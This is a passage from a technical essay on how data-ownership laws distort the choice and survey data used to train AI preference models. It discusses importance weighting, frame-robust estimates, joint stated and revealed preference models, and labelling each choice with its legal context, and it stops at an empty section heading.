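Each younger user gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each older user gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. She then multiplies each record's term in the training sum by its weight and minimises the sum of −w ln P. The 800 younger users now count as 500 people, the 200 older ones also count as 500, and the estimate returns to 52%.

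The correction makes the result less precise because a few heavily weighted people now determine much of it. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 640 instead of 1,000. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, note that the loss grows as the weights become more unequal. They add that a firm can't reweight unless it knows the make-up of both its sample and its target population. Start-ups that relied on votes from the website Product Hunt, for instance, knew who their customers were but not how many of the voters were women.

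This kind of weighting leaves the gap between the two regimes intact. Suppose 6% of younger users and 14% of older users buy privacy in regime B. If the developer corrects both logs for age, she gets 52% for regime A and 10% for regime B. In the original example, the two groups of users were already alike, so every weight is 1 and the correction changes nothing. The gap arises among people of the same age, and it would also arise among people who share any other trait on which the two groups match.

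The second use of weights is to decide how much each regime counts. If regime A gets weight w and regime B the rest, the combined estimate is

share who choose privacy = 0.52w + 0.10(1 − w)

This gives 18.4% when w is 0.2, 31% when it is 0.5 and 43.6% when it is 0.8. Privacy scores above $2 only if regime A gets more than about 95% of the weight. The developer can't determine the right weight from the data, because a model can reproduce any of these averages equally well.

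Giving each legal regime equal weight is not neutral. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) describes a referendum in which the wording of the question sways some voters. If officials randomly give half the voters each wording, the swayed voters split evenly and pull the result towards 50%, which could change the outcome if the measure needs a supermajority. A developer may have a reason to treat one regime as the standard, but it would have to be normative, because the logs don't show which regime should be the standard.

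### Estimating who would choose the same under both laws

Goldin and Reck separate people whose choices depend on the circumstances from those who would choose the same thing anyway. They study frames, which are features of a decision, such as which option is the default, that change what some people choose without changing what they want. In their opening example, 40% of customers let an internet company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Each customer faces only one policy, so nobody can identify the individuals who would have chosen differently under the other. Goldin and Reck show that, under four assumptions, one can still work out the size of each group.

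The first assumption, frame separability, is that a person's preference doesn't depend on the frame. If she picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season isn't a frame, because it changes what she wants. Frame exogeneity requires the people in each frame to be alike, as they would be if a researcher had assigned them to frames at random. Under the consistency principle, anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option. Frame monotonicity requires the frame to push everyone it affects in the same direction.

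Now treat the two privacy regimes as frames. In regime B, 10% of users pay for privacy. Under monotonicity, these people would also have kept it in regime A, where the law was on privacy's side. In regime A, 48% take the money, and by the same reasoning they would also have kept their $2 in regime B. The remaining 42% switch, ending up with privacy if they own it and with money if they don't. So 58% of users are consistent, and the share of them who prefer privacy is

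0.10 / (0.10 + 0.48) = 17.2%

A preference model trained to match this figure would score privacy 1.57 below $2. A model trained on regime A alone would score privacy 0.08 above $2, and one trained on regime B alone would score it 2.20 below $2.

The estimate describes only the consistent users. If a share s of the switchers prefer privacy, the share of all users who do is 0.10 + 0.42s. The data don't restrict s, so this share could be anywhere from 10% to 52%. The weighted average gives the same result when s equals w, so giving regime A half the weight amounts to assuming that half of the switchers prefer privacy.

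The range widens if some people react perversely, for instance by wanting privacy only once they learn that a firm controls it. Suppose all the regime B buyers are like this and would have sold in regime A. Then none of the 52% who keep their privacy in regime A would have bought it in regime B. The share of people who really prefer privacy could range from zero, if neither group does, to 62%, if both do. Without monotonicity, the 17.2% figure for consistent users becomes an upper limit.

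The other assumptions are also harder to meet for a law than for a default. Separability holds in the example partly because the starting money in regime B removes the wealth effect, and real laws rarely remove it. If holding the right also changes what people want, the law is like the season in the hot chocolate example, and the 52% and the 10% could each accurately describe preferences under their own laws. Exogeneity fails wherever local attitudes to privacy have shaped the law.

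The consistency principle fails when people make the same mistake under both laws. A user who doesn't realise how much her data reveals might sell it in regime A and decline to buy it back in regime B, and the developer would conclude that she doesn't value privacy. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method removes only the mistakes caused by the frame they observe. Consistency also depends on which laws are compared. Someone who chooses the same way under regimes A and B might choose differently under a third, in which a users' association held the right and negotiated for everyone.

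It also depends on the price. Some of the 42% who switch would sell at $50, and some would buy at ten cents. Goldin and Reck show that an economist who observes choices at many prices in both frames can repeat the calculation at each price and build a demand curve free of the frame's effect, if she can determine what the switchers want.

### What the switchers want

Goldin and Reck tested the method on pensions. In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company stopped asking new employees whether they wanted to join its pension plan and began enrolling them unless they declined. The employer added 50 cents to each dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of pay. Enrolment was 49.1% under the opt-in policy and 85.9% under the opt-out policy. The same arithmetic as before implies that 63.2% of employees were consistent and that 77.7% of these preferred to enrol.

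The other 36.8% went along with whichever policy they found on arrival. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what Goldin and Reck assume about them:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
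| They are no keener to enrol than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

All these rows assume monotonicity. Without it, Goldin and Reck could conclude only that at least 35% of employees wanted to enrol.

The second row is probably wrong. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. If the same pattern holds among people with equal pay, the switchers were less keen to enrol than everyone else. The fourth row corrects for this by matching employees on four recorded traits. This is importance weighting again, with consistent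 employees standing in for switchers who resemble them. It works only if nothing else affects both what people want and how easily a default sways them. The last row assumes that making an active choice takes effort, and that within each group of similar employees only those with enough to gain make one. Under that assumption, switchers don't mind much either way, which is why only slightly more than half of them prefer to enrol.

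Goldin and Reck had some outside evidence that their estimates reflected real interests. Employees kept the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to join. The groups that left soonest also had the lowest estimated preference for enrolment. A developer could check privacy estimates in a similar way, for example by testing whether groups with a stronger estimated preference for privacy also have more to lose from a leak.

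A more direct way to learn about switchers is to change how strongly the frame sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this a decision quality instrument, and give time pressure and simpler forms as examples. In their invented figures, making the privacy choice easier moves the share of customers who allow data use from 40% to 45% under opt-in, and from 65% to 50% under opt-out. The consistent share rises from 75% to 95%. A quarter of the newly consistent customers (5 points out of 20) prefer to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. The legal equivalent would be a reform that reduced the paperwork for trading a right but left the right with its original holder. If paperwork had been stopping people from trading, the reform would reveal what they want. But if users hold on to their data because they feel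 it is theirs, simpler forms will not make them consistent.

### Whose choices reach the log

A law can also affect who appears in the data. Lin and Strulov-Shlain asked 5,028 American Facebook users for the lowest price at which they would share five kinds of data with researchers and advertisers, including their posts and their lists of friends. Participants selected for a real sale sold their data if a randomly drawn price was at least what they had asked, so it was in their interest to answer truthfully. Everyone answered using a list of prices, with "yes, share" already ticked for some (opt-out), "no" ticked for others (opt-in), and no answer ticked for the rest. The prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100.

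In the journal version of *Choice Architecture*, the opt-out default lowered valuations by 22% compared with opt-in, and the lower price range lowered them by 37% compared with the higher one. Every participant owned the data and was asked to sell it, so the experiment shows that a ticked box can change valuations even when the legal right stays with the same person. It doesn't measure the gap between regimes A and B.

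The people who asked for the least money were on average younger, poorer and less educated, and they clicked on more Facebook adverts. People with these traits also tended to respond more strongly to the defaults and price ranges combined. Most of this pattern came from the price range, whose effect on a person had a correlation of −0.46 with their average valuation, compared with only −0.04 for the default. Opt-out therefore lowered most people's valuations by a similar proportion, while low prices had the greatest effect on people who already valued their data least.

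A company that chose its default and price range to collect as much data as possible would thus tend to over-represent such people in a sample of a fixed size. When Lin and Strulov-Shlain held the price paid for data constant and switched to the least biased combination of default and price range, the average difference between those who shared their data and all participants fell by 46%, while the amount of data fell by only 8%.

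Weighting by age, income and education can correct for this imbalance, but only among people who share some data. Participants answered 18.3% of the valuation questions by refusing to share at any price. If a firm may record behaviour only with consent, such refusals leave it with no records to weight. Giving extra weight to older users who did share would use their choices to represent older users who refused, even though the two groups made different choices about privacy.

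The experiment also bears on monotonicity. The lower price range reduced most valuations but raised the share of participants who refused at any price from 15.5% to 21.2%. Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that this was a backlash, or that participants whose price was far above the listed range wrote "never" to save effort. If it was a backlash, the lower prices moved some people in the opposite direction from the rest, which violates monotonicity. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found no such split for defaults, so monotonicity seems a safer assumption for a ticked box than for a change in price. A new privacy law could easily change both defaults and prices.

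### Whether a law's effect ends with the law

Comparing regimes also requires the developer to know which law shaped each choice, and that may not be the law in force at the time. *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages* (Falk, Fehr and Zehnder, 2006) gives reason to think so, based on a laboratory labour market with 240 students in Zurich. In each round, a student playing a firm could offer a wage to three students playing workers. Each worker first stated the lowest wage she would accept, her reservation wage. A worker who turned down an offer earned nothing in that round, so anyone who cared only about money should have accepted almost any wage. In five sessions, the students played 15 rounds without a minimum wage and then 15 with a minimum of 220 points. The other five sessions reversed the order.

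The rules without a minimum wage were identical in both orders, but the workers behaved differently. Before any minimum had existed, the median reservation wage was 150 points, and 28% of the stated wages were 200 or more. After a minimum was removed, the median was 200, and 52% were 200 or more. A model trained on whether workers would refuse an offer of 199 points would score refusing 0.94 below accepting with the first set of data and 0.08 above it with the second.

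Falk and colleagues suggest that the minimum wage gave workers a lasting feeling of entitlement to high pay, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the workers had also grown used to receiving about 238 points a round. In two further sessions, a non-binding guideline of 220 points raised the average reservation wage from 115 to 154, so even a rule without legal force can change what workers demand. The evidence that the effect persists is also limited. It compares different students, and the rise in the average reservation wage, from 145 to 157, wasn't statistically significant. Very low demands also became more common. Each session lasted about two hours, which is too short to show how long such an effect would last outside the laboratory.

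If such effects do persist, they can mislead a developer who compares choices before and after a reform. Suppose a country moves the right to data from users to the firm, and the users still feel that the data is theirs. If 25% of them now buy privacy instead of 10%, Goldin and Reck's formula puts the share of consistent users who prefer privacy at 25 / (25 + 48), or 34%, twice the original 17%. The developer would then mistake the old law's influence for a preference that exists independently of law.

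A right can also affect choices about other things. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires, believing it belonged to the state. It was privately owned, and in 1984 the province passed a law to expropriate the land for the occupants. Some owners accepted compensation, and the families on their land received legal titles. Other owners went to court, and most of the families on their land still had no title two decades later. *Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) compares the two groups using a 2003 survey. The families couldn't have known in 1981 which owners would sue, and Di Tella and colleagues found the two groups had been similar when they arrived.

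Among squatters without titles, 32% said that a person could succeed on her own, compared with 44% of those with titles. Similarly, 49% of untitled squatters called money important for happiness, compared with 67% of titled squatters. Titled squatters were also more likely to say that other people could be trusted, but the two groups did not clearly differ on whether effort pays off. On an index from 0 to 4 of beliefs that favour a free market, untitled squatters scored 1.84, titled squatters 2.30 and the general population of Buenos Aires 2.34.

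The titled families still held their titles when they answered, so the study doesn't show that a right's influence outlasts the right. It also measured what people said, which may differ from what they would do. But if owning land makes money seem more important, a land title could make someone more willing to accept $2 for her data. A developer who recorded every data protection law would still miss this effect, and choices made under different data protection laws might differ because of land law.

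### Learning one reward from several environments

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer a reward from the way an expert behaves, have worked out when a second environment helps. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the difficulty with a single expert. An action can be attractive in itself or because of what it leads to, and behaviour alone doesn't separate the two. A graduate who takes a badly paid job may enjoy the work or may expect a promotion. For an expert whose choices are noisy, the reward r for taking action a in situation s satisfies

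r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to situation s′, and γ is how much she cares about the future. The number λ measures how noisy her choices are, and v(s) is the total value to her of being in situation s, including everything that may follow. An observer can know all of these except v, and any choice of v gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

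A second expert with the same reward but in a different environment adds a second equation for each action in each situation. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives a set of linear equations in the unknown values. With 10 situations and 3 actions, there are 30 equations and 20 unknowns, two for each situation. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identified, up to an added constant, exactly when the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns, here 19.

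This result can help when laws change the consequences of a choice. Suppose one country lets users cancel a sale of data within a month and another makes every sale final. If users in both countries want the same things, the difference in how readily they sell is evidence of how much they fear later consequences rather than how much they dislike selling.

But the theorem assumes a shared reward, and users in regimes A and B may not have one. They make a single choice with nothing to follow it, so γ drops out and the equation reduces to the ordinary choice formula, which can't fit both regimes with one set of scores. Data from a third or fourth country would not remove the contradiction. A developer could still use the theory to detect problems. If there are more equations than unknowns and no solution exists, the experts don't share a reward or she has described their environments wrongly.

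Rolland and colleagues also consider parts of an environment that change on their own whatever the expert does, such as the weather or the stock market. They prove that if the reward may depend on such a variable in any way, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. For example, adding a bonus for every sunny day would not change any predicted decision, because the expert's decisions don't affect the weather. An individual user has similarly little control over the law in force. Her choices under it may show how she ranks the options it leaves her, but not how much she would like to live under a different law. Rolland and colleagues show that limiting the reward to a few chosen features can make it easier to identify, but the developer then has to decide in advance which features people may care about.

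### Why countries differ in more than one law

All these methods work best when one law changes and everything else stays the same, but two countries rarely differ in only one way. A country that lets users sell their data may also require firms to delete it on request, impose larger fines and have faster courts. If its users keep their privacy 42 percentage points more often than users elsewhere, the gap could come from any of these differences or from higher incomes. Ten laws that each take one of two forms can combine in 1,024 ways, several times the number of countries, so most combinations never occur and positivity fails for them.

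If a developer assumes that each of the ten laws adds a fixed amount to privacy's score, regardless of the other laws, she only has to estimate ten effects and the score without any of the laws. But this assumption is often implausible, because legal rights depend on one another. A right to refuse data collection is worth little to someone who has no right to know that a firm is collecting her data, and a right to compensation is worth little where courts take 20 years to award it.

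Comparisons are more convincing when a single rule separates people who are otherwise alike. Di Tella and colleagues point out that beliefs and property normally influence each other, since people who value wealth work harder to acquire it. They therefore compared neighbours instead of people in different cities or countries. Decisions by the original landowners determined which squatters received titles. The pension study likewise compared people whom the same employer had hired before and after one policy change. For data rights, a developer might compare customers of firms just above and just below the size at which a privacy law begins to apply, provided the customers hadn't chosen their firm because of the law.

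Such a comparison isolates the effect of one law given the other laws in force there. The Buenos Aires families received their titles in a country where an expropriation dispute could last for decades, and a title might change beliefs less where squatters had little reason to fear eviction. A developer who trains a model on a comparison from one country and uses the model in another assumes that the right has the same effect under both countries' other laws.

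## Pairing what people say they want with what they choose

A developer with data from only one country can't compare people's choices under different laws, but she can ask people there what they would do under another law. For instance, she can survey regime A users, who own their data, about whether they would pay for privacy if the firm owned it. Their answers provide the comparison that positivity requires, which is missing from the log of their choices.

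Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report in words, ratings or answers to hypothetical questions, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose. A user who refuses $2 for her data has a reason to think first because her choice has consequences, but she chooses under the law as it stands. Her answer to a survey question has no consequences for her, so she may give it carelessly or to look good, but the question can assume any allocation of the legal right. The proposal is to collect both kinds of preference from the same people and use their statements to estimate how much the law contributed to their choices.

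### A model for two kinds of data

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published early versions of the method for forecasting travel in 1990. The transport researchers Bhat and Castelar describe a long history of combining the two kinds of data since then. Environmental economists use similar models to estimate willingness to pay.

A railway study shows how the method works. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, studied a route with 26 trains a day, four of which had better carriages at the same fare. Those four were always full, so ticket sales couldn't show how many more people wanted them. The researchers recorded how rail, bus and car passengers had travelled. They also asked the bus and car passengers which they would prefer if, for example, 13 trains a day had the better carriages. The model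 has one equation for each source:

value in a choice = βx + αw + noise

value in a statement = βx + γz + noise

Here x contains whatever matters in both settings, such as travel time and cost, and the taste weights β are the same in both equations. The terms in w affect only choices, while those in z affect only statements and include biases in how people answer and services that exist only in the survey. Statements may also be noisier than choices, so the choice formula for statements multiplies every value by a scale μ, which is below 1 if statements are noisier. The researchers then look for the β, α, γ and μ that maximize the joint probability of all the choices and statements.

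In the rail study, the estimate of μ was 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1, so the statements were about as noisy as the choices. The model predicted that running 13 trains with better carriages would add about 289,000 rail trips a year, or 5.4%.

To adapt the model to legal rights, a developer would add an entitlement term to w, indicating whether the person holds the right, and leave it out of the statement equation. In the railway study, Morikawa and colleagues wanted to forecast behaviour, so they kept the terms specific to choices and dropped those specific to statements, except the one for the new carriages. A developer who wants to know what people desire would instead drop the entitlement term from the choice equation. Both uses start from the same estimates, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

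### What must hold for the entitlement term to be recovered

The choice data gave the developer two equations with three unknowns, d + a = 0.08 and d − b = −2.20. Here d is privacy's lead over $2 when nobody holds the right, a is the effect of holding the right, and b is the effect of lacking it. If a survey measured d, she could solve for a and b.

Suppose she asks regime A users to imagine that nobody owns the data yet and that they can have either privacy or $2. If 37% pick privacy, its lead in the survey is −0.53. This is μ times d, so she also needs to know μ. She can estimate it from something that varies in both sources, such as the price:

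| | Share choosing privacy over $2 | Share choosing privacy over $4 | Fall in privacy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in regime A | 52% (lead +0.08) | 28.5% (lead −0.92) | 1.00 |
| Statements, with no owner | 37% (lead −0.53) | 26.3% (lead −1.03) | 0.50 |

The extra $2 shifts what people say they want half as much as it shifts what they choose. If a dollar matters equally in both, the difference is due to noise and μ is 0.5. Dividing −0.53 by 0.5 gives d = −1.06, so 26% of people would prefer privacy to $2 if nobody held the right, and a and b are both 1.14. A developer who ignored the noise would report 37%.

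This calculation assumes that people have the same tastes in both settings. If they are more casual about imaginary dollars than real ones, the estimate of μ will include the difference and d will be wrong. In the rail study, business travellers' choices implied that an hour was worth about 1,500 yen to them, while the statements implied 400 yen and the joint model 560. All three figures are imprecise. SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, a software tutorial, describes the Swait–Louviere test, which checks whether the two sources are consistent with one set of tastes.

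Morikawa and colleagues published enough figures to run such a test. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the data, falls from −420.43 for two separate models to −427.59 for the joint one. Twice the drop is 14.3. If tastes were the same, a value above 7.8 would occur only about one time in 20, so we can reject the hypothesis that tastes are shared. But the test exaggerates the evidence because it treats the 434 statements as independent, when they came from at most 114 people. The statements also came only from bus and car passengers, whereas the choices included rail passengers, so the two sets of tastes may belong partly to different people. Collecting both kinds of data from everyone would avoid that problem.

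The scale is also easy to get wrong. In *Combining RP and SP data*, Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007) warn of biases in a popular shortcut for estimating it, and compare the shortcut with a more flexible model that allows for repeated answers from the same person.

Data on what people say they want and data on what they choose must also describe the options in the same terms, which is harder for chatbot replies than for train journeys. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much seven attributes of a reply mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models. People's stated priorities matched the attributes they perceived in replies, but revealed little about the concrete features they rated highly, such as length. Adding personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13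 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of the pooled data.

People may use the same word to mean different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people who appear to share a value such as truthfulness define it in varying and conflicting ways. If one user takes "privacy" to mean secrecy from an employer and another takes it to mean fewer adverts, a single weight for privacy can't link both users' statements to their choices.

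### Whether survey answers are free of entitlement

The hardest condition to meet is that the right affects choices but not statements. Suppose some of its effect, c, also reaches the survey answers. The survey then measures d + c instead of d, so the model's estimate of desire includes c. In the example, c could be 0.57, which would give d = −1.63 and a = 1.71. Then 16% of people, not 26%, would prefer privacy if there were no right, but every figure in the table would be the same. The survey adds one equation but also one unknown, unless the developer assumes that c is zero.

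There is good evidence that what people say they want also depends on who they are told holds the right. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would ask $80 to give access to it. That ratio is 16 to 1, whereas studies of other goods often find about 2 to 1. Nobody's actual legal rights changed between the two questions, only which party the question treated as holding the right. At $20 a month, most people would refuse to buy privacy and most would refuse to sell it, so the survey answers have the same problem as the choices in regimes A and B. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, also found an endowment effect for privacy, in a field experiment.

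Asking people to value data without saying who owns it doesn't solve this problem. One study used conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between packages with different features and prices, and valued protection of personal information on websites at between $30.49 and $44.62. But the working-paper version of *What Is Privacy Worth* points out that the method can't distinguish what people would pay to protect their data from what they would accept to give it away. Respondents who aren't told who owns the data may assume the ownership rules they know. Even telling them that nobody owns it works only if they can set those rules aside.

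People's legal rights may also affect what they say they want. Di Tella and colleagues found that squatters with and without land titles gave different survey answers. Transport researchers call a similar problem state dependence, meaning that a person's answers about hypothetical journeys depend on how she travels now. They can estimate this effect because their respondents travel in different ways. The effect of data ownership can't be estimated this way in a country where every user owns her data, because there are no users without that right for comparison.

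If a developer can survey people under two laws, she can test the assumption by asking similar groups the same question, worded so that it assigns the right to no one. Suppose 45% of regime A users and 30% of regime B users pick privacy over $2. Their leads are −0.20 and −0.85, and dividing the difference by the μ of 0.5 gives about 1.3. The corresponding gap in choices is 2.28, so more than half of the law's effect also appears in what people say they want. Equal answers would be encouraging, though both groups could still share a bias unrelated to the right. The test also needs data from two comparable regimes, which the survey was meant to make unnecessary.

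Winegar and Sunstein are more pessimistic about surveys than this test implies. They say both measures are unreliable because people have behavioural biases and lack information, and they advise policymakers to give either little or no attention unless someone takes steps to overcome these problems. In their survey, people asked for significantly more money when a prompt mentioned health data than when it mentioned demographic data. A user who hasn't thought about what her data contain may have no settled value for the developer to recover, regardless of who holds the right in the question.

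Asking both the buyer's and the seller's question is still useful for forecasting. If regime A users' answers shift when the survey asks them to imagine that the firm holds the right, the developer can apply that shift to their recorded choices to predict what they would do as buyers under regime B. The railway survey produced the same kind of forecast, for trains that weren't yet running. The developer has to assume that an imagined change of law affects people as much as a real one would, and her forecast doesn't show which regime's behaviour is closer to what people want.

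### How well people put their preferences into words

Statements also depend on how well people can describe what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 American adults. Each subject chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and they had a reason to write clearly because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. The subjects then made 13 new choices, and the researchers checked how many of these the language model Claude Opus 4.5 could predict from the instructions and how many from the first 13 choices.

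Claude correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier choices and 71% from the written instructions. With no information about the subject, it correctly predicted 65%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, as long as neither lottery was plainly better in those choices. Results varied widely between people. Earlier choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects, instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

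Ellis and Huang asked each subject to decide whether an agent should rely on their choices or their instructions. Among subjects for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the source that worked better for them, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. A developer therefore can't resolve a conflict between choices and instructions just by asking users which to trust.

Much of the gap arose because subjects found it hard to write instructions. When the researchers had Claude write them from each subject's 13 choices, predictions from those instructions were right 73% of the time. Claude's versions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. This would be a poor way to correct choice data shaped by legal rights, because instructions written from someone's choices carry over any effect the law had on those choices. A developer might mistake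 them for independent evidence of what the person wants.

The lotteries involved no legal right, so the experiment shows how well people articulate preferences but provides no evidence about entitlement. Its scoring would also be misleading if a right were involved. Ellis and Huang treated the subjects' later choices as the correct answers, which makes sense when nothing systematically distorts those choices. If regime A users made both the earlier and later choices about privacy, the law would affect both in the same way. The earlier choices would predict the later ones well partly because of that shared influence, and an accurate statement of what users want could score worse.

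### Answers that change with time and wording

The joint model treats what people say they want as fixed, but Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral Change or Noise?* that people's answers can change. They asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, answers to the repeated pairs changed 6–20% of the time on average. The more a comparison required people to weigh one consideration against another, the more often they changed their answers.

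Some participants gradually came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow a change that comes from moral reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but that choices alone don't show which has happened. Random changes do limited damage to the joint model because μ allows for noise. A lasting change is more serious because if users come to care less about privacy between making their choices and answering the survey, the model will attribute the difference to the legal right. Repeating the survey questions before and after the recorded choice would help detect such a change.

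The wording of a question can change people's answers even when their aims stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chatbot on a preference model. Subjects first learned how many points a vehicle won or lost for each action, then compared pairs of routes. The researchers wanted some subjects to judge a route by the points earned along it, and others by how good the vehicle's decisions were.

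Showing people the relevant figure beside each route moved their answers strongly towards the intended standard, as did training them to calculate it. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers significantly towards points earned, but asking which reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question designed to encourage one standard significantly moved people towards a different one. The wording tests had only nine or ten subjects per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

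A developer could similarly train people to answer as if nobody owned their data. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught their subjects the scores, so they knew what the subjects were trying to achieve and could tell whether the new answers described it better. A developer doesn't already know what users want for their privacy, so can't make the same check. If a user's answers change after the training, she may have learned to set ownership aside, or she may be giving the answers the training led her to think were correct.

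### When choices and statements disagree

What people say they want can differ greatly from what they choose even when their legal rights are the same. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) examined young adults' social media feeds and found that feeds built from what participants said they wanted had less in common with the engagement-maximising feed than a random ordering did. The study suggests ranking by stated preferences, because the engagement feed put engagement ahead of trustworthiness. Both feeds concern the same users under the same law, so a developer would be wrong to fit a choice-only term to this gap and call it entitlement.

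In the privacy example, let h be how much factors other than the right make choices favour privacy more than statements do. Comparing choices with statements then gives a + h = 1.14 in regime A and b − h = 1.14 in regime B. Adding these equations removes h and gives a + b = 2.28, but that is just the gap between the two regimes' choices, which the developer knew before she ran the survey.

She also has to decide whether h, which we'll suppose is 0.5, is part of desire. If it comes from paperwork that discourages people from selling, she should probably exclude it, which leaves d at −1.06 and the share who prefer privacy at 26%. But people may also think harder about what a firm could do with their data when the sale is real. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) separates a taste for privacy from the money that people expect to lose by revealing information.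 On average, people valued the taste alone at between $0.14 and $2.37 per demographic fact, though some valued it far more. If a real sale makes users think about the expected loss and a survey doesn't, h contains a genuine reason for wanting privacy. Adding h to d would then give −0.56, and 36% of people would prefer privacy.

A developer could give a language model both sources and let it settle such conflicts, but the outcome would depend on which model she used. In the lottery experiment, predictions based on subjects' choices conflicted with predictions based on their instructions in about a quarter of cases. When Ellis and Huang supplied both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of its conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. They suggest the difference comes from how the two companies train their models. Neither model had information about why a subject's instructions and choices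 differed.

Agreement between the sources can also be misleading. If 52% of regime A users chose privacy over $2 and, after correcting for noise, 52% also said they preferred it, the joint model would estimate that the right had no effect. That would be correct if the law had influenced neither answer. But the figures would be the same if owning their data had made users value privacy more in both the survey and the sale. Telling these cases apart would require data from people living under a different law.

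## Recording the legal context of each choice and conditioning on it

The corrections described so far try to remove the law's effect from choice data. A developer can instead leave it in and label each choice with the law it was made under. A preference model trained on labelled data from regimes A and B can then learn a separate score for privacy under each, rather than one score that fits both.

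The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that many comparisons in preference data, perhaps most, are non-basic, because some unstated fact could reverse them. For example, the better answer to a question about etiquette may depend on where the user lives. A model trained on data that omit such facts may learn whatever the annotators assumed. "Privacy or $2?" is non-basic because most users choose privacy under regime A and most choose the money under regime B.

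Labelling also keeps other corrections possible. A developer needs to know what the law allowed to list the options people had, and she needs to know which legal regime each choice came from to compare regimes. But a labelled model contains two scores for privacy, and the labels don't show whether either score reflects what people want apart from the law.

### A record for two choices

The proposed record below describes two users from the privacy example. The user in regime A turned down the firm's offer of $2 for her data. The user in regime B kept his $2 instead of spending it on privacy. The dates and confidence figures are illustrative.

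| Field | User in regime A | User in regime B | Source and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Country A, 3 March 2026 | Country B, 3 March 2026 | Server log, 98% |
| Who held the right to the data | The user | The firm | Legal clerk, 95% |
| Could the holder sell it? | Yes | Yes | Legal clerk, 95% |
| Options the law removed, from a fixed list | None | Refusing access free of charge; selling access | Legal clerk, 90% |
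| What happens if the user does nothing | She keeps her privacy | He keeps his $2 and the firm uses his data | Product records, 98% |
| Cost of turning down the offer | She forgoes $2 but keeps the service | He forgoes privacy but keeps the service | Product records, 90% |
| Did the user know who held the right? | Yes | No, he thought he did | One survey question, 70% |

A clerk can usually find out from a statute who held the right and whether the holder could sell it. Everyone in the same legal position on the same day gets the same entry, so the clerk can label thousands of choices with one search.

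The row on removed options depends on which options were listed to begin with. The clerk's list had two, refusing access without paying and selling access, and regime B removes both. A list written from the firm's side might include using the data without asking, which regime A removes and regime B allows. The developer should therefore publish the list along with the record.

The record can list facts that bear on coercion, such as what the user would have lost by refusing and whether a rival app offered the same service on other terms, rather than include a field for whether the user was "coerced". Filling in that field would require a judgement that no statute search can settle. Suppose an app shuts out anyone who won't share data. Whether its users were coerced or merely traded data for access depends partly on whether they already had a claim to use the app, so two careful annotators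 could agree on every fact and still fill in the field differently.

### What published datasets record

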